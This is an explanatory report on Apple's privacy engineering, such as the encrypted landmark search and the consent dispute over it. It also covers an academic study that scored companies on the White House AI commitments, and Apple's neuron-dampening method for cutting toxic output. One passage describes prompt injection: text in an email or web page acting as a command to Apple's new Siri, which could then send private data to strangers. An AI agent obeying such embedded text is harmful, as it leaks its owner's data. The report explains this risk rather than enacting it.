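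Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with data it cannot read. In a simplified example, a phone has a server add 5 and 7 without revealing either number. The phone adds a secret 40 to the 5 and a secret 31 to the 7, then sends the server 45 and 38. The server returns their sum, 83, and the phone subtracts the two secret numbers, which total 71, to get 12. Real schemes are far more elaborate and can also measure how similar two embeddings are.

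Apple uses one of these schemes in Enhanced Visual Search, a feature it described in October 2024 that finds landmarks in a user's photos. A model on the phone picks out the part of a photo that may show a landmark and turns it into an embedding. The phone encrypts the embedding and sends it to Apple, whose server compares it with a database of landmarks and returns encrypted scores that only the phone can decrypt. The server searches just one section of the database to save time, and the choice of section could reveal something about the photo, so the phone mixes in fake queries and sends everything through another company's relay. Apple puts ε at 0.8 for each user's photo library.

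Technically, this is among the strongest privacy work Apple has published, but it caused an outcry because Apple had turned the feature on by default. The developer Jeff Johnson drew attention to the default setting in December 2024, and *Privacy of Photos.app's Enhanced Visual Search* (Tsai, 2025) collected the reactions. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, said he would have liked to study the design first, but he learned of the feature only when it was already active on his phone, while he was on a vacation and had taken about 400 photos of recognizable places. Johnson argued that privacy means ownership as well as secrecy, so no encryption can replace consent.

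Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* answers the worry about secrecy but not the complaint about consent. According to Apple, the decryption keys stay on the device, the company does not store requests after returning the results, and users can turn the feature off. Becker had reported in *No opt-in* that opting out apparently did not undo the transfer, but if Apple's account is right, there is nothing left on its servers to delete. According to Kun's *FHE and the public*, two of the feature's developers did not directly address the complaint about consent when they presented the feature at a conference in March 2025.

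Turning the photo feature on by default is defensible, because people tire of permission requests and many would never find a feature that was off. But Apple could have asked first, as it does before it collects noisy votes about email and before some features send a prompt to Google, even though it says both are private.

### Research on AI's risks, or product engineering?

Most of this work solves problems Apple faced in building its products. Apple built Private Cloud Compute to offer models too large for a phone, and the synthetic emails help it write better summaries. Others can still learn from the results, because Apple released its homomorphic encryption library as open source and the paper *Scalable Private Search with Wally* describes the search method behind Enhanced Visual Search.

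Apple also does some research on the risks that AI itself poses to privacy, such as how much of its training data a model memorizes and might repeat to strangers. Of the 24 publications that Apple listed from its 2026 workshop, six have "memorization" in the title, and Apple researchers worked on two of those. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* is a theoretical study of memorization. The other is about helping models memorize more facts, which is not a privacy aim. Most of the 24 came from universities and other companies, so the workshop is better evidence that Apple supports the field than that it leads it.

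AI assistants that act for their users pose a newer risk. The Siri that Apple presented in June 2026 can read messages and email and take actions in apps. Sullivan points out that text in an email or on a web page may work as a command to such an assistant, which could then send private data to a stranger. Private Cloud Compute offers little protection against this, because the assistant would be using access its owner had given it. The workshop covered the security of AI agents, but the papers on that topic came from Google and a group led by the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Apple may well be working on the problem privately.

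The title of commitment seven refers to research, but the text requires only "advancing privacy", which covers both studying AI's risks and engineering a safer product. A company can therefore satisfy this part of the pledge with work that protects only its own customers. Apple earned the privacy point in the 2025 study of the commitments.

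## How outside assessors judged Apple's delivery

Wang and colleagues gave Apple four of a possible 30 points, the lowest score of any company, and one of the four was the privacy point. On commitment seven, however, Apple met two of the four indicators, as many as Anthropic, one of the study's top scorers. Apple met them through its published work on AI safety and privacy, not its research on bias.

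### How the study worked

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving 480 scores in all. They started with each company's main documents on generative AI, such as technical reports, safety frameworks and usage policies. For every score, they then ran an automated search that asked an AI search service what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might count, and they reviewed the pages it returned. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship as of 31 December 2024, the cutoff for all evidence. Apple's flagship was the set of language models behind Apple Intelligence.

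The researchers accepted only what companies had deliberately published about themselves. News reports, leaks and outside tests did not count, either for a company or against it. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and the company may still have done the work in private. They acknowledged this, and that only commitment six requires companies to publish anything. They still thought it fair to judge public promises by public evidence, and argued that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or finances. The rule favors companies that disclose more about their work, which puts Apple at a disadvantage.

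Two of the researchers scored every question independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed on a score for each. The researchers describe the initial agreement as substantial, which is a little generous. Two people who each awarded about half the points at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attributed the disagreements mainly to the commitments' ambiguous wording, and also to uneven documentation from the companies.

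### Four points out of 30

Apple scored four points, or 13.3%, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI and an average of about 53%. The next-lowest companies, including Adobe and Scale AI, scored 11 points each. Some scores differ between versions of the paper (Microsoft has 83.3% in one and 73.3% in another), but Apple's is the same in both.

Apple earned two of its four points for AI safety research and privacy, both under commitment seven, which makes up 13% of the test. The other two were for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by the government's standards agency, and for reporting what its models can do. All 16 companies earned those two points, and they were the only ones Apple earned on the 26 indicators outside commitment seven, a score of 7.7%.

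The table compares Apple with six other companies on the four indicators.

| Company | Trust and safety teams | AI safety research | Privacy | Children | Commitment seven | All commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | no | yes | yes | yes | 75% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | no | yes | no | yes | 50% | 80.0% |
| Amazon | no | yes | yes | yes | 75% | 66.7% |
| Salesforce | no | yes | yes | yes | 75% | 50.0% |
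| Nvidia | no | yes | no | no | 25% | 50.0% |
| Adobe | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 36.7% |
| Apple | no | yes | yes | no | 50% | 13.3% |

The difference between Apple's score of 50% and the 55% average is too small to be meaningful. There are only four indicators, so a scorer's decision on one of them moves a company's score by 25 percentage points, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all scores.

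### The safety research that earned a point

To earn the point for AI safety research, a company had to produce research or tools for building safeguards and running safety evaluations. Apple qualified with *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), which described a way to make a trained language model produce less toxic language without retraining it. Most of the researchers worked at Apple, including Luca Zappella and Nicholas Apostoloff, who also worked on several of the company's papers on bias.

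The method relies on the fact that some of a model's neurons, the small units that make up the network, respond more strongly to toxic text than to harmless text. It has three steps:

1. Feed the model 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments from Wikipedia, and record each neuron's strongest response to each comment.
2. Give each neuron a score A, the probability that it responds more strongly to a random toxic comment than to a random harmless one. A neuron that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5, and one that always can scores 1.
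3. Turn down every neuron that scores above 0.5, by multiplying its output by α = 1 − 2(A − 0.5).

A neuron with a score of 0.75 keeps half its strength, and one with a perfect score is switched off. A developer can write these changes permanently into the model's weights, so the model runs no slower.

On Mistral-7B, an open model, the method cut the score on a standard toxicity test from 0.380 to 0.173, a 2.2-fold reduction. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but its score on common-sense questions did not change. On GPT2-XL, an older model, the reduction was much smaller, at 1.3-fold. As a check, the researchers turned down random neurons in another model, MPT-7B. This made its predictions worse but barely changed its toxicity, which is good evidence that the method finds neurons that contribute to toxicity.

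A cruder approach, completely silencing a chosen number of the most toxic neurons, worked even better on Mistral-7B, cutting toxicity by a factor of 3.7. But it barely helped the two Falcon models, and a developer has to find the right number of neurons for each model. Suau and colleagues' method needs no such tuning. It also cut toxicity by half on average when they added instructions designed to provoke toxic output.

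This research is useful, and Apple released the code. But like most of Apple's papers on bias, it tested only other developers' models, so it doesn't measure how toxic Apple's own models are.

### Privacy, trust and safety, and children

To earn the privacy point, one of 30 available, a company's efforts had to reduce risks from the text a model generates in response to prompts or from the storage of user data. Apple's strongest work, Private Cloud Compute, plainly fits because it deletes a user's data after each request. OpenAI earned the same point for documentation about limiting personal information in its training data and its models' output. A yes-or-no score cannot distinguish a new kind of server system from a well-written policy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators may be reductive in this way.

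Apple failed the indicator on trust and safety teams, but so did almost every other company, so the result does little to set Apple apart. The researchers looked for a team that the company named explicitly, with enough resources or authority to deal with risks such as bias and misinformation. Only Google and Inflection qualified, because they made trust and safety checks part of the pre-launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team.

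Its failure on protecting children stands out more, because at least half of the companies earned that point and the bar was fairly low. The written criterion refers to working with groups such as Thorn, a nonprofit, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to combat child sexual abuse material. It also mentions designing AI services and tools that reduce the risk of such abuse. In practice, one partnership or safeguard could be enough:

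- Adobe compared files with databases of known abuse material and blocked any matches.
- Anthropic reported such material to the National Center.
- Palantir had a partnership with the National Center.
- Salesforce had a role in a technology task force, for which the study cites a source from 2019.

Apple's zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence of this kind, which does not establish how well Apple protects children. Wang and colleagues note that preventing a model from generating abuse material and monitoring how young children use a chatbot protect children in very different senses. Their criterion is mostly about sexual exploitation, so a phone maker's parental controls, for instance, would not obviously count.

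Encryption alone would not have kept Apple from earning the point either. Meta earned it for its partnerships even though, as the researchers point out, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### How far to trust the score

Wang and colleagues' scoring is weakest as a measure of commitment seven in its treatment of bias. They gave Adobe no points for its researchers' work on fairness in language models because they "do not consider this as AI safety research". By that rule, Apple's studies of pronouns and stereotypes would also have earned no points, although its paper on toxic language earned one.

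That boundary is odd for a commitment whose title mentions bias but not toxicity, though much of the fault lies with the White House's drafting. Apple did not earn the point for the indicator that most directly concerns bias, which belongs to commitment six and covers whether a company reports its model's effects on risks such as fairness and bias.

The scoring was also lenient on commitment seven. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Because of this rule and the ban on outside evidence, an audit such as the one AI Forensics later published could not have lowered Apple's score.

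Apple had just over five months between signing and the cutoff, while every other company had at least 15. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. More time might explain some of the difference, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

On the other hand, the search went back to the start of 2023, so Apple could earn credit for nearly 19 months of work before it signed. *Whispering Experts* appeared in July 2024, the month of the signing, so the research behind it must have been done earlier. The technical report that earned Apple the point for describing its models' capabilities came out three days after the signing. Five months was also long enough to fill some of the gaps. Every company except Apple had published a list of inappropriate uses for its AI, which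 takes a few pages.

Apple got no credit for reporting safety evaluations, although the study acknowledges that it reported some. Under the scoring criteria in the longer version of the paper, the evaluations had to cover severe risks, such as help with chemical or nuclear weapons, and not only toxicity and bias. Nvidia lost the same point because its published evaluations did not cover such weapons. A more lenient scorer could have given Apple the point, since the commitment mentions dangerous capabilities only as an example of what to report. Apple would then have had 5 points, or 16.7%, and would still have come last.

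Apple had several other near misses:

- It described internal red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but not the risks that the testers covered.
- It used outside testers too, but did not describe a detailed program.
- Its bug bounty covered Private Cloud Compute but not AI systems, which cost it two points.
- It said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so.
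- It discussed a limitation of using language models as graders, but none specific to its own models.

With all six of these points and the one for safety evaluations, Apple would have scored 11, the same as the next-lowest companies, though those companies also narrowly missed some points.

The study's treatment of watermarking widened the gap between Apple and the other companies. Companies whose flagship models produce no sound or images automatically received all four watermarking points, and Scale AI got 4 of its 11 points this way. Apple offers image generation, so it had to earn these points and got none. Without the watermarking commitment, Apple would have 4 of 26 points and every other company would have at least 7. Apple's last place is therefore a solid finding, though the size of the gap depends on debatable scoring choices.

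### Other reviews of the commitments

Journalists had reviewed the commitments a year after the first companies made them, but concentrated on those companies. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting.

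Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed AI companies' safety efforts, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center saw "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. He added that companies published too little for outsiders to check what their red-teaming covered or found. Apple's description of its red-teaming lost points for much the same reason.

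The reviewers disagreed about whether OpenAI's bug bounty covered problems with its models. Transformer reported in July 2024 that it excluded them, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points for including them, citing OpenAI's own 2023 announcement. If Transformer was right, OpenAI's program had a gap similar to the one for which Apple lost two points, and Wang and colleagues slightly overstated the difference between the two companies.

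### What the researchers recommended

Wang and colleagues directed much of their criticism at the design of the commitments, and they made three recommendations to governments.

The researchers want each commitment to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. For bias, that might mean publishing the results of a named test for every model a company releases. They argue that such detail wouldn't make the commitments unreadable, because it could go in an appendix.

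The researchers also want governments to tailor commitments to each company or its role in the AI industry. Some signatories, for example, had promised to protect model weights although they largely did not develop models. The researchers prefer the approach of the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. For Apple, a tailored commitment could cover features that run unprompted on a phone, such as notification summaries.

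Finally, they recommend that the public be able to verify what companies do rather than rely on the companies' own assurances. Meta, for instance, said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. They had more praise for a web page on which Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and matches them to its actions. The page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept its promises.
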